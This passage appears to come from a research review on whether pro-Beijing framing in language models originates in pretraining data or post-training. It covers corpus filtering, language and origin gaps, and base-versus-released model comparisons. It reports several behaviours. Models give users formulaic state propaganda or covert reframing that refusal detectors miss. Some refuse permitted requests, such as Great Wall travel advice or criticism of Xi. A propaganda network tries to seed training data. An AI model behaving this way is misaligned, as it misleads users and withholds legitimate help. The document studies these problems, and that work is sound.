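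The scripted-news condition also used only documents from the government, whereas under a quarter of the CulturaX documents matched state text even on the most affected political subjects. The experiment did not test a mixed corpus with, say, 5 per cent scripted news, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much slant a realistic mixture would cause.

Llama 2 was also small and trained on little Chinese text, so a few million tokens of news may have supplied much of what it learned about how Chinese people write about politics. Qwen was trained on far more Chinese text, and the same articles would probably change its answers less. But a Chinese developer's corpus may contain much more official text to begin with, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

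The researchers also did not reproduce any Chinese developer's post-training. A company that has to pass the government's tests trains its models on politically sensitive questions, probably at length and in Chinese. This post-training might add little slant if the base model already leaned towards the government, or supply nearly all of it if the base model was neutral. The released models could look the same in both cases, and the Llama experiments are compatible with either.

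### Changing the corpus

If the framing comes from the corpus, the obvious remedy is to change the corpus. The Latvian company Tilde did this by filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data for its base model. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *TildeOpen LLM*. It has 30 billion parameters, and they trained it from scratch on text in 34 European languages. They believe nobody had filtered propaganda out of a training corpus in this way before.

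They first removed whole websites, using blacklists that covered outlets banned under EU law, sites blocked by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network. This group of pro-Russian sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and investigators concluded that its apparent aim was to get its claims into AI training data rather than to reach human readers.

The Russian text still contained a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. The team then sorted the documents into 200 topics, using a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together. They deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

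Bergmanis and colleagues justify this by pointing to Russian law. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 severely restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects therefore tends to express one view, because the state punishes people who express others. Much the same argument applies to Chinese text about Xinjiang.

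The topic filter removed documents based on their subject, regardless of what they said about it. It would probably remove an exiled Russian journalist's article about the war along with the state's version, and the team concede that they may have lost forum discussions that reflect Russian society. The model's knowledge of the war must therefore come mostly from text in other languages. Judging by the Llama experiments, some of that knowledge might carry over into its Russian answers, especially from Ukrainian, which shares most of its alphabet with Russian.

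TildeOpen shows that a developer can filter a corpus on this scale, but not whether the filtering changed the model's answers. To test that, the team would have had to train a second model on the unfiltered text. Training the first took about 1.5 million hours of graphics-processor time, and the team says it could not run such comparisons because of the computing required. It tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation, but not political bias, and it warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

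In Chinese training data, a blacklist of state media sites would miss most of the official wording. A developer could instead delete pages that match known state articles, as Waight and colleagues did when preparing their sample of ordinary web text. But training Llama 2 on that sample still made it more favourable to the government. Deleting official text also doesn't restore what censors removed, so the developer would need to add other sources, such as foreign reporting or the work of Chinese writers abroad.

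Only someone who trains a model from the start can change its original corpus. People who download Qwen start from Alibaba's weights, but they could continue its pretraining on more critical Chinese text, which would be the Llama experiment in reverse. Text seen late in training has extra influence, which makes such experiments weaker evidence of where framing comes from but would help people who want to change it. With less compute, they could skip the further pretraining and train the released model on different answers, as Nous Research did with Arete-27B.

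## Comparisons of released models by country of origin and language

Few researchers can retrain a large model, but anyone can ask several released models the same questions and compare the answers. If a model's position comes from the corpus, the model should favour the government more in Chinese than in English, because most state media and censored text are in Chinese. If the position comes from the developer's choices, Chinese models should differ from foreign ones in every language.

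### The language gap and the origin gap

The language gap is the difference between one model's answers to the same question in Chinese and in another language. The origin gap is the difference between Chinese and foreign models' answers to the same question in the same language.

Suppose researchers ask a Chinese model and an American model 100 questions about Chinese politics, in both Chinese and English, and count the answers with pro-government framing. The numbers in this example are invented.

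| Invented example | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 60 | 40 |
| American model | 25 | 10 |

The Chinese model scores 60 in Chinese and 40 in English, a language gap of 20 points. The American model scores 25 in Chinese and 10 in English, a gap of 15 points. The origin gap, which is the Chinese model's score minus the American model's, is 35 points in Chinese and 30 in English.

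On the simplest interpretation, Chinese text in the corpus caused the American model's 15 points, since its developer did not have to satisfy Chinese regulators. Similar text could explain most of the Chinese model's 20 points. Such text seems a poor explanation for the 30 points between the two models in English, so those would come from the Chinese developer's post-training.

Measuring refusals can give a different result from measuring framing. If the Chinese model refused 30 questions in Chinese and 28 in English, its language gap in refusals would be only 2 points. Someone counting only refusals would conclude that language hardly mattered, even though the model's framing changed a good deal.

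### Chinese models refuse more often

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot) with five American ones, three from OpenAI's GPT series and two versions of Llama 2. They tested most of them in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. Their 145 questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, except for Ernie Bot, from which they obtained fewer.

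They identified refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a method that agreed with human judgements more than 90 per cent of the time. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time, and a version of Llama 2 labelled "uncensored" had the highest rate among them.

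The Chinese and foreign models were closer on accuracy. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the lowest rate among the Chinese models, 8.3 per cent, was within the foreign models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. This measure includes some pro-government framing, such as leaving out the Great Firewall, but also mistakes that arise because a model has little information about a subject.

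Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether the corpus could explain the difference. Every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, as a corpus explanation predicts. But refusal rates differed much less between languages than between Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu concluded that training data might contribute to the gap between models but could not explain all of it.

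This conclusion is reasonable for refusals, because post-training is the most obvious way to produce them. The language test counted only refusals, so it provides little evidence about framing.

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, which avoided dissidents and repression. They had checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on these subjects. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models shrank. If Chinese models refused more because they were less capable, or because Chinese customers wanted something different from a chatbot, the gap should have been similar on both kinds of question. Pan and Xu took the result as support for their view that companies restrict political answers to comply with the law.

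But a model trained on a censored corpus would also do worst on the sensitive questions, because censors delete text about dissidents and protests and leave text about regulations and national leaders. The less sensitive subjects include top leaders, about whom the government publishes a great deal. A model could answer every question about them entirely in the government's terms without raising its refusal rate.

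ChatGLM is more useful for separating the two explanations. The version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused less than any Chinese model released later. Foreign models showed little change over the same period. Chinese web text had already been censored for decades, so new post-training is a more obvious explanation for the sharp rise in refusals than the corpus. Still, this is a single model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may explain why it refused so little. The Measures also applied to training data, so companies may have changed their corpora at the same time.

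DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest that a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong may have triggered the refusal. The web has plenty of advice for visitors to the Great Wall, so a gap in the corpus is a very unlikely cause. An overcautious filter or overcautious post-training would explain the refusal better.

Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. They also used only one wording per question, and warn that calling Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" might produce more censorship than calling him an artist.

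### American models favour Beijing more in Chinese

After finding that training Llama 2 on scripted news changed its answers most in Chinese, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial American models. They wrote questions about political leaders, institutions and systems, put them to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, and translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to the Chinese government, without knowing which language it was originally in.

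For the 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. Unlike the gaps in points in the invented example, these percentages show how often the Chinese version was more favourable, so 50 per cent means no language gap, and a small difference in tone counts as much as a large one.

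The researchers then used a language model as the judge, which let them test more models. The judge chose the Chinese version for 68.8 per cent of the questions about China with Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent with GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent with GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent with Claude Opus. For both companies, the larger model had the larger gap.

The models also tended to answer more favorably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the governments of English-speaking countries. Sympathetic coverage in Chinese state media might explain the results for Russia and North Korea, which patriotism among people who write in Chinese would not directly explain.

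Because researchers' questions can differ from those people really ask, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Their last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. In countries with a less free press, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. The answers differed little, or were more critical in the national language, where the press was freest. The pattern held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

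In the study, the gap varies strongly with press freedom, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because people everywhere write more kindly about their own country in their own language. But this is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many respects, including how much text they put online.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to pass China's tests before releasing these models, so pretraining is the most likely source of most of their language gap. Post-training may also contribute, because both companies train their models to answer in Chinese, and the people who write or score the Chinese examples may have political views of their own. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the gap with enough fine-tuning, or by translating questions without showing users. A model without a language gap could therefore still have learned from state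 media.

### Two ways of writing Chinese

English and Chinese differ in much more than the amount of censored text. Ahmed and colleagues made a closer comparison by asking models the same questions in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They scored the answers partly with the classifier they trained to recognise sanitised text.

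The study found evidence of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. According to a summary by Lantern, these were seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Their answers to questions in simplified Chinese were more neutral, less opinionated and more like sanitised text. Each model showed a statistically significant difference on at least one measure, which is a fairly weak test. With four independent measures and a 5 per cent threshold, a model with no bias would pass about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), although seven unbiased models would almost never all pass.

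A more neutral answer is pro-government framing only when it is neutral because it omits something, such as the detention of Uyghurs. A measure of tone cannot establish whether an answer is neutral for that reason.

According to another summary by Lantern, Ahmed and colleagues asked questions in English and requested answers in Chinese, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The language of the question and the language of the answer therefore both seem to affect the bias.

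### Current models and the stated country of deployment

Most of the models in these studies are now old. A more recent comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), was published in October by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. Ozerov put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and scored their answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable). Answers scored higher if they agreed with the Chinese government's positions, described it positively or defended its authority.

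Most of the models gave more favourable answers in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Answers in simplified Chinese were also slightly more favourable than those in traditional Chinese.

DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions, while other recent Chinese models seldom refused and often endorsed the government's position. Refusal rates would therefore now understate how much most Chinese developers' models differ from models made elsewhere. DeepSeek's score depends on how one counts refusals. Ozerov's charts let readers count them as neutral or pro-China, or exclude them.

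Chinese models varied in their answers and did not always favour the government. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and cited the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims.

Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to guess what kind of answer the user expects. To test this, he used a hidden instruction to tell each model that it was working inside a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Telling Chinese models that they were deployed in the United States generally made their answers less pro-government.

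A language gap may therefore depend on more than how much Chinese text supports the government, because a question in Chinese also suggests that the user is in China. A model could learn from its corpus that mainland companies follow the official line, or a developer could train it to be more careful with domestic users. In either case, if a model becomes more critical when the user's stated country changes, censorship did not remove all critical text from its corpus.

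The format of the test also affects the results. When models had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the test expected. Chinese models running inside software for coding agents typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often. The size of either gap may therefore differ from one kind of test to another.

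*Model Audit*, a page on the website of Waight and colleagues' project, reports a surprisingly small language gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Under their method of choosing between paired answers, the model's Chinese answer was the more favourable for 59 per cent of the questions about China, a lower share than for any of the four American models in the original study.

The result does not mean that DeepSeek was less pro-government than those models, because a model that repeated the official position equally in both languages would score 50 per cent. The page also leaves out every question that a model refused in either language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of the audit's questions. If it refused mostly the sensitive ones, the remaining questions would be those on which its answers in the two languages differed least. Vals AI tested a different DeepSeek model and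 scored the strength of each answer, so the two findings are compatible.

### From refusal to reframing

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (August 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues measured refusals and framing separately in models that can interpret images. They tested seven Chinese models and two foreign ones, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral. They ran the released weights themselves, so no company's external filter affected the answers.

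They collected 200 photographs on subjects including Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, and asked each model to describe them in Chinese and in English. In further tests, they distorted some images or replaced the image with a written request such as "Please tell me about Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo." The tests produced 21,708 answers altogether. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the government's narrative.

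| Models | Framing, Chinese | Framing, English | Refusals, Chinese | Refusals, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Two foreign models | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

The difference in framing between Chinese and English answers is 11.6 points for the Chinese models and 4.8 for the foreign ones. The difference between Chinese and foreign models is 12.3 points in Chinese and 5.5 in English. Both groups refused slightly more often in English, the reverse of the language difference in framing. Counting only refusals would have missed the effect of language on framing, which appeared in all nine models.

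The language gap was more than twice as large for the Chinese models as for the foreign ones in percentage points. But the foreign models started from a much lower rate in English, and their rate rose by at least as large a proportion. Asking in Chinese multiplied the odds of framing (the rate divided by one minus the rate) by about 3 for the Chinese models and about 4 for the foreign ones. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these effects.

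Both groups having learned from similar Chinese web text could explain a similar shift in odds, if something else made the Chinese models more pro-government in both languages. The similar shift does not prove this, since post-training could also change the odds by a constant factor.

The evidence for the origin gap is weaker than the evidence for the language gap. With Opus as the judge, framing was 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models as in the foreign ones. The ratio was 1.6 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and also 1.6 by the majority verdict of three human experts on a sample of 200 answers. Any two experts agreed about framing on only 65 per cent of the sample, and both model judges missed more than half of the answers that the majority had marked. The study included only two foreign models, so it could not establish an origin gap for Chinese and foreign models in general.

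Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that can interpret images.

| Model | Refusals | Pro-government framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Pro-government framing increased with every generation, while refusals fell until the last, when they rose slightly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a similar shift in text models. Users who receive a refusal know that the model has withheld something, but they may not realise this when a fluent answer calls a prison a school. In a check by Yang and colleagues, software that looks for refusal phrases flagged 73 per cent of explicit refusals but under 5 per cent of the answers with pro-government framing.

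Yang and colleagues consider the Qwen trend more consistent with changes in post-training than with a stable corpus. The trend would also fit the Chinese rules, which penalise models for refusing too many political questions. But Alibaba may also have changed the corpus between generations. The models differed in size, and the last had a new architecture.

Newer models may also recognise more of the photographs. A model can call a camp in Xinjiang a training centre only if it recognises the camp; otherwise it can only describe men sitting in rows. When the researchers removed this difficulty by naming the subject in writing, the rate of framing across all nine models was 36.5 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent for photographs of the same subjects. Refusals rose from 1.4 to 25.0 per cent. The slant therefore seems to come mostly from what the models learned about language rather than from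 how they process images.

Like Pan and Xu, Yang and colleagues found a larger gap by country of origin on sensitive subjects. The gap was 12.5 points for photographs of subjects that China censors and 3.2 points for milder political ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. They argue that this makes a general difference in training data a less likely explanation. But a censored corpus could produce the same pattern, because it lacks critical text on those subjects in particular. Yang and colleagues also say that a gap between languages cannot show whether the corpus or post-training is responsible.

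### Taiwan and Xinjiang

The overall rates combine Taiwan and Xinjiang with many other subjects, and there is less evidence on either one alone. Euronews (2026), reporting on Pan and Xu's study, listed Taiwan's status and ethnic minorities among the subjects that triggered refusals.

Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots in English and Chinese on pro-Beijing claims that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, considers false. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time. This figure combines both languages, so it does not show whether the failure rate differed between them. In both languages, the chatbots readily used official wording on Taiwan, asserting that it is part of China and that there is no such thing as a Taiwanese president.

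The wording also appears when nobody has asked about politics. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. In the study of vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL wrote a Chinese description of a photograph of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration and called the flag beside him "a flag of Taiwan Province".

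The German broadcaster DW found that DeepSeek's chatbot answered differently in Chinese and English when asked about Xinjiang. Its Chinese answer described the camps as "vocational education and training centers established to maintain stability" and claimed they had wide public support. Its 677-word English answer mentioned mass detention, torture and forced assimilation, but two seconds later the service deleted it and suggested talking about something else. The service did the same with an answer about Taiwan.

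The English answer shows that the model could describe the detentions critically. A filter outside the model appears to have deleted that answer. A researcher who saved only the final replies would have recorded pro-government framing in Chinese and a refusal in English, and would have missed how the model's two original accounts differed.

Qwen3.5-9B gave a similar official account in Chinese when Yang and colleagues showed it a photograph of detainees in a Xinjiang camp. It called the place a vocational training centre and blamed "foreign forces" for the idea that it was a re-education camp. American models can also describe Uyghurs differently depending on the Chinese script used. Ahmed and colleagues present ChatGPT's replies in simplified and traditional Chinese to "Tell me about the Uyghur people" as an example of censorship bias.

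### Other explanations for the gaps

A simple equation makes the assumptions behind these comparisons clearer. Suppose the rate of pro-government framing, F, is the sum of a part from the corpus, C, and a part from post-training, P. The real effects may not add up so neatly, but the equation is enough to show the problem. A model's language gap is then

F(Chinese) − F(English) = [C(Chinese) − C(English)] + [P(Chinese) − P(English)]

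Attributing the language gap to the corpus assumes that post-training had the same effect in both languages, so that the second bracket is zero. This is doubtful for Chinese models, because a developer preparing for the government's tests would probably write most of its political examples in Chinese, and their effect might carry over only partly to English.

In the invented example, such training could produce the Chinese model's results by itself. Suppose its corpus alone would lead to pro-government framing in 10 answers in each language, and post-training added 50 in Chinese and 30 in English. The model would then give 60 such answers in Chinese and 40 in English, and the whole 20-point gap would come from post-training. The larger language gaps that Vals AI found in Chinese models could have arisen this way, or from a larger share of official text in their corpora.

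The origin gap in English raises a similar problem:

F(Chinese model) − F(American model) = [C(Chinese model) − C(American model)] + [P(Chinese model) − P(American model)]

Attributing the gap to post-training assumes that the two pretraining corpora had the same effect in English, which may not be true. If filtering under the Chinese data standard left mostly official accounts in the Chinese model's English data too, the model could give 40 pro-government answers in English without any political post-training.

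American post-training complicates both comparisons. Training a model to give balanced answers may hide a slant that it learned from Chinese text. If this training is mostly in English, the slant will remain in Chinese and the gap between the two languages will grow. If it is thorough in both languages, that gap may disappear. The gap between American and Chinese models would then partly reflect how much slant the American company had corrected, as well as what the Chinese company had added.

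Some American post-training may work in Beijing's favour instead. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The Board asked ten models, nearly all American, to produce political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries.

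Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and produced all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about Xi, and one of its replies included a warning that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. The Board ran the tests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

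These refusals probably come from general training to be cautious about illegal content, since no American company has an obvious reason to protect Xi in particular. Counting them makes American models look more like Chinese ones, although the two groups' refusals may have different causes.

The comparisons are most informative when one explanation accounts for little of the result. Chinese regulation of post-training cannot explain why GPT-4o favours Beijing more in Chinese, so the corpus is the better explanation. Official text in the corpus does not explain why DeepSeek refuses to help a tourist visit the Great Wall. When a Chinese model repeats the government's account of Xinjiang, both explanations are plausible in either language. Testing its base model would help to separate them, because a base model has had no post-training.

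## Comparisons of a model before and after post-training

A base model and the released model made from it share a pretraining corpus. If the base model describes the Xinjiang camps as foreign reporters do and the released model calls them vocational training centres, the corpus alone cannot explain the change. No other test is as direct without access to a developer's data. In the earlier equation, C was the part of the pro-government framing that comes from the corpus and P the part that comes from post-training. Subtracting the base model's rate from the released model's gives

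F(released) − F(base) = (C + P) − C = P

The corpus term cancels, which it did not reliably do in comparisons between languages or between countries.

Comparing a model's answers before and after post-training can identify the stage that changed the answer, but not where the wording came from, since post-training can make a model more likely to give an official account it learned in pretraining. The comparison is easier to interpret when the base model already gives the official account, because then pretraining was enough to produce it.

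### How to question a base model

A base model may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. The simplest way around this is to write the start of a sentence, such as "The facilities that China built in Xinjiang are", have the model complete it many times, and count how often it gives each account of the facilities. But a researcher could get a different account from the same model by choosing a different opening.

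Another method is to put a few example questions and answers before the real question, so that the most probable continuation is another answer. Researchers can then score the base model's replies by the same criteria as the released model's. But the examples also influence how the model answers. After three encyclopedic answers it will probably write a fourth, and if none of the examples is a refusal, it will seldom refuse. A low refusal rate in a base model prompted this way is therefore weak evidence about what it learned.

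Researchers can also compare the probabilities of two continuations, a and b, after the same text x:

log-odds = log P(a | x) − log P(b | x)

A value of 0 means the two are equally probable, and +1 means a is about 2.7 times as probable as b. The measure works on both base and released models, but it favours short phrases because a phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "Vocational education and training centres" could get a lower probability than "camps" even in a model trained mostly on state media. Using the letters A and B for the two answers avoids this, but some models favour one letter whatever it stands for. The method also can't detect refusals, and it may compare two replies that the model would hardly ever give.

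### Seven models before and after

Few studies have put political questions about China to both the base and released versions of a Chinese model. None appears to have measured how often each version of Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM or 01.AI's Yi repeats official claims about Taiwan or Xinjiang, or refuses to answer. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) came closest. It compared the base and released versions of four Chinese and three Western models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured which side they took in invented disputes between countries.

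Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries and filled in the names of eight countries, two at a time. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down and kills the crew. A claims a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. They asked the model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They calculated the log-odds of the letters A and B instead of having the model write an answer. They averaged the results over both orders of the countries, so a model that always favoured the letter A would score zero.

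Their main results use 31 scenarios in which the preferred country usually changed when the question did, as a real preference would require. These are the scores for the Chinese models when asked in English, where a positive number means the model favoured China:

| Model | Base | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 |
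| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 |

Only Alibaba's post-training clearly produced a model that favoured China. The base version of its model, Qwen, was close to neutral, and the released version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Baichuan's released version was not statistically distinguishable from neutral, GLM's was slightly unfavourable to China, and Yi became less favourable to China in post-training.

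All three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma) moved against China in post-training, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Except for GLM's, the base models all scored between −0.73 and −0.15, regardless of country. So on this test, most of the gap between Qwen and the Western models appeared in post-training, and both Alibaba's and the Western companies' post-training contributed to it. Bladon and Bent emphasise that six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but if each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

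The results in Chinese suggest that the corpus also has an effect, though a smaller one. All seven base models favoured China more when asked in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, all seven would move in the same direction by chance only about one time in 64. Base models have had no political post-training, at least in principle, so this supports the view that Chinese text in the corpus causes part of the language gap. But Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, and that official style may have made the models favour China more. Qwen's base model shifted by only 0.13 and was still close to neutral in Chinese. The released version scored +1.92 in Chinese, lower than in English.

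Bladon and Bent's conclusion that geopolitical bias originates in post-training is too strong for what they measured. They deliberately left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen because their method required disputes in which the two countries could swap roles. A model can be neutral about an imaginary border skirmish and still have learned only the official account of the camps in Xinjiang.

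Qwen's preference for China also weakened when Bladon and Bent asked it to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Its log-odds fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country. The even split may partly reflect a preference for one answer letter, which cancels out when the countries swap places. Instructing Qwen to be as neutral as possible roughly halved the preference.

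The format of the replies also made the models' choices hard to measure. GLM's released version begins its answer with a line break and Yi's often begins with a bracket, so at first both put almost no probability on A or B. Before Bladon and Bent corrected for this, Yi seemed to have moved towards China. They could not correct the measurement for Mistral's base model, which put only 0.04 per cent of its probability on the two letters. They also accept that a base model may have a preference that a multiple-choice question does not reveal, in which case post-training might have made an existing preference visible rather than created it.

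Researchers can compare models' internal activity without using their answers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then ranked 518 groups of other prompts by how much the two models still differed. With Qwen2.5 as the suspect, prompts related to political censorship ranked far higher than chance, scoring 0.54 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order averages 0.16. A second measure of the difference gave 0.30. Qwen2.5 therefore seems to process these subjects unusually, as expected if its developer had trained it specially on them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likewise reports internal features linked to Chinese government positions in Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. But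 a difference in internal activity could accompany a refusal, a denial or a careful factual answer.

### Qwen's instructions to itself

Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China was no stronger on sensitive subjects, such as nuclear programmes and internal affairs, than on procedural ones, such as trade and maritime boundary disputes over matters like fishing zones. Among eight invented countries, Qwen also favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least. One would expect a preference this broad if post-training rewarded positive answers about China in general rather than set answers on a list of topics.

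*The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, an early 2026 issue of Alex Colville's newsletter for the China Media Project, reported more direct signs of such training. Colville asked Qwen3, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, about China's international reputation. He wrote the first line of the reasoning himself, phrasing it as the model's reminder to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge" about what to say about China, and began a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with instructions to keep the answer positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements and avoid negative or critical statements. Its answer contained nothing negative.

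Colville repeated the test several times and got the same list. When he replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the model produced a call for neutral and objective language instead. His opening line assumed that fine-tuning had taught the model what to say, but if that line alone had produced the call for positivity, it should have done so for the other three countries too.

The list is text that Qwen3 generated, not a copy of its training instructions. A model has no reliable record of which training stage it learned something from, and Qwen3 would probably have produced some list of rules even if Alibaba had never given it any. Official Chinese writing often calls for positive coverage of the country, so a base model might complete the sentence similarly. Colville tested only one question, and only on the released version. His result is good evidence that Qwen3 treats China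 differently from three other countries, and suggestive evidence that post-training is the reason. Giving the same opening line to Qwen3's base model would be an easy way to find out more.

### Two DeepSeek models from one base

DeepSeek trained both its general chatbot V3 and its reasoning model R1 from the same base model, so differences between them come from post-training.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China, all of which R1 censored. In 97.3 per cent of cases, R1 gave a formulaic reply that praised China without properly answering the question; the rest were refusals. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

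On the same prompts, V3 gave formulaic pro-China answers 12.9 per cent of the time and refused 0.5 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the difference between V3 and R1, because Naseh and colleagues had kept only prompts that R1 censored. But they also wrote 2,880 new questions in 96 categories without filtering them this way, and R1 censored more than 90 per cent of the questions in 86 of the categories. The two models therefore do seem to differ greatly, mostly in how they frame their answers rather than in how often they refuse.

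*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a difference in the same direction on Taiwan's sovereignty. In Chinese, R1 scored 0 out of 10 and DeepSeek's earlier chat model scored 5. R1's written reasoning included the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which reads more like guidance for answering than text from a web page.

These results are the best available evidence that post-training can greatly increase pro-government framing on the subjects Beijing cares about most. They do not show that the base model was neutral, because V3 had also been post-trained, which may have suppressed a slant from the corpus or added one, and because an answer can favour the government without being formulaic. Researchers also have to avoid filters outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's own API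 sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer from R1.

### Crossing Chinese and American training

If the corpus and post-training have separate effects, the most informative models combine a base from one country with post-training from another. DeepSeek made several by distillation, or training one model on text generated by another. It trained smaller models, starting from Qwen or Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples generated largely by R1.

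| | Chinese post-training | American post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese base** | R1: mostly formulaic pro-China answers on sensitive subjects | R1 1776 and Arete-27B, both retrained from released Chinese models |
| **American base** | R1 distilled onto Llama: almost no censorship in one study, many refusals in another | Llama 3.3: answers the China-related subjects that the distilled version refuses |

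If pro-government answers required a Chinese corpus, the Llama distillations of R1 should not give them. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The 8-billion-parameter version censored 0.25 per cent of them (about 25 prompts) and the 70-billion-parameter version 0.15 per cent (about 15). Most of these prompts concerned Tiananmen.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a quite different result for the 70-billion-parameter version. They used an automated search to find subjects that a model avoids, had the model write six requests about each one, and counted a subject as refused if at least half the requests failed. The distilled model refused subjects in every China-related category they list, including Taiwan and Xinjiang, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system, while the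 ordinary Llama 3.3 refused subjects in none of these categories.

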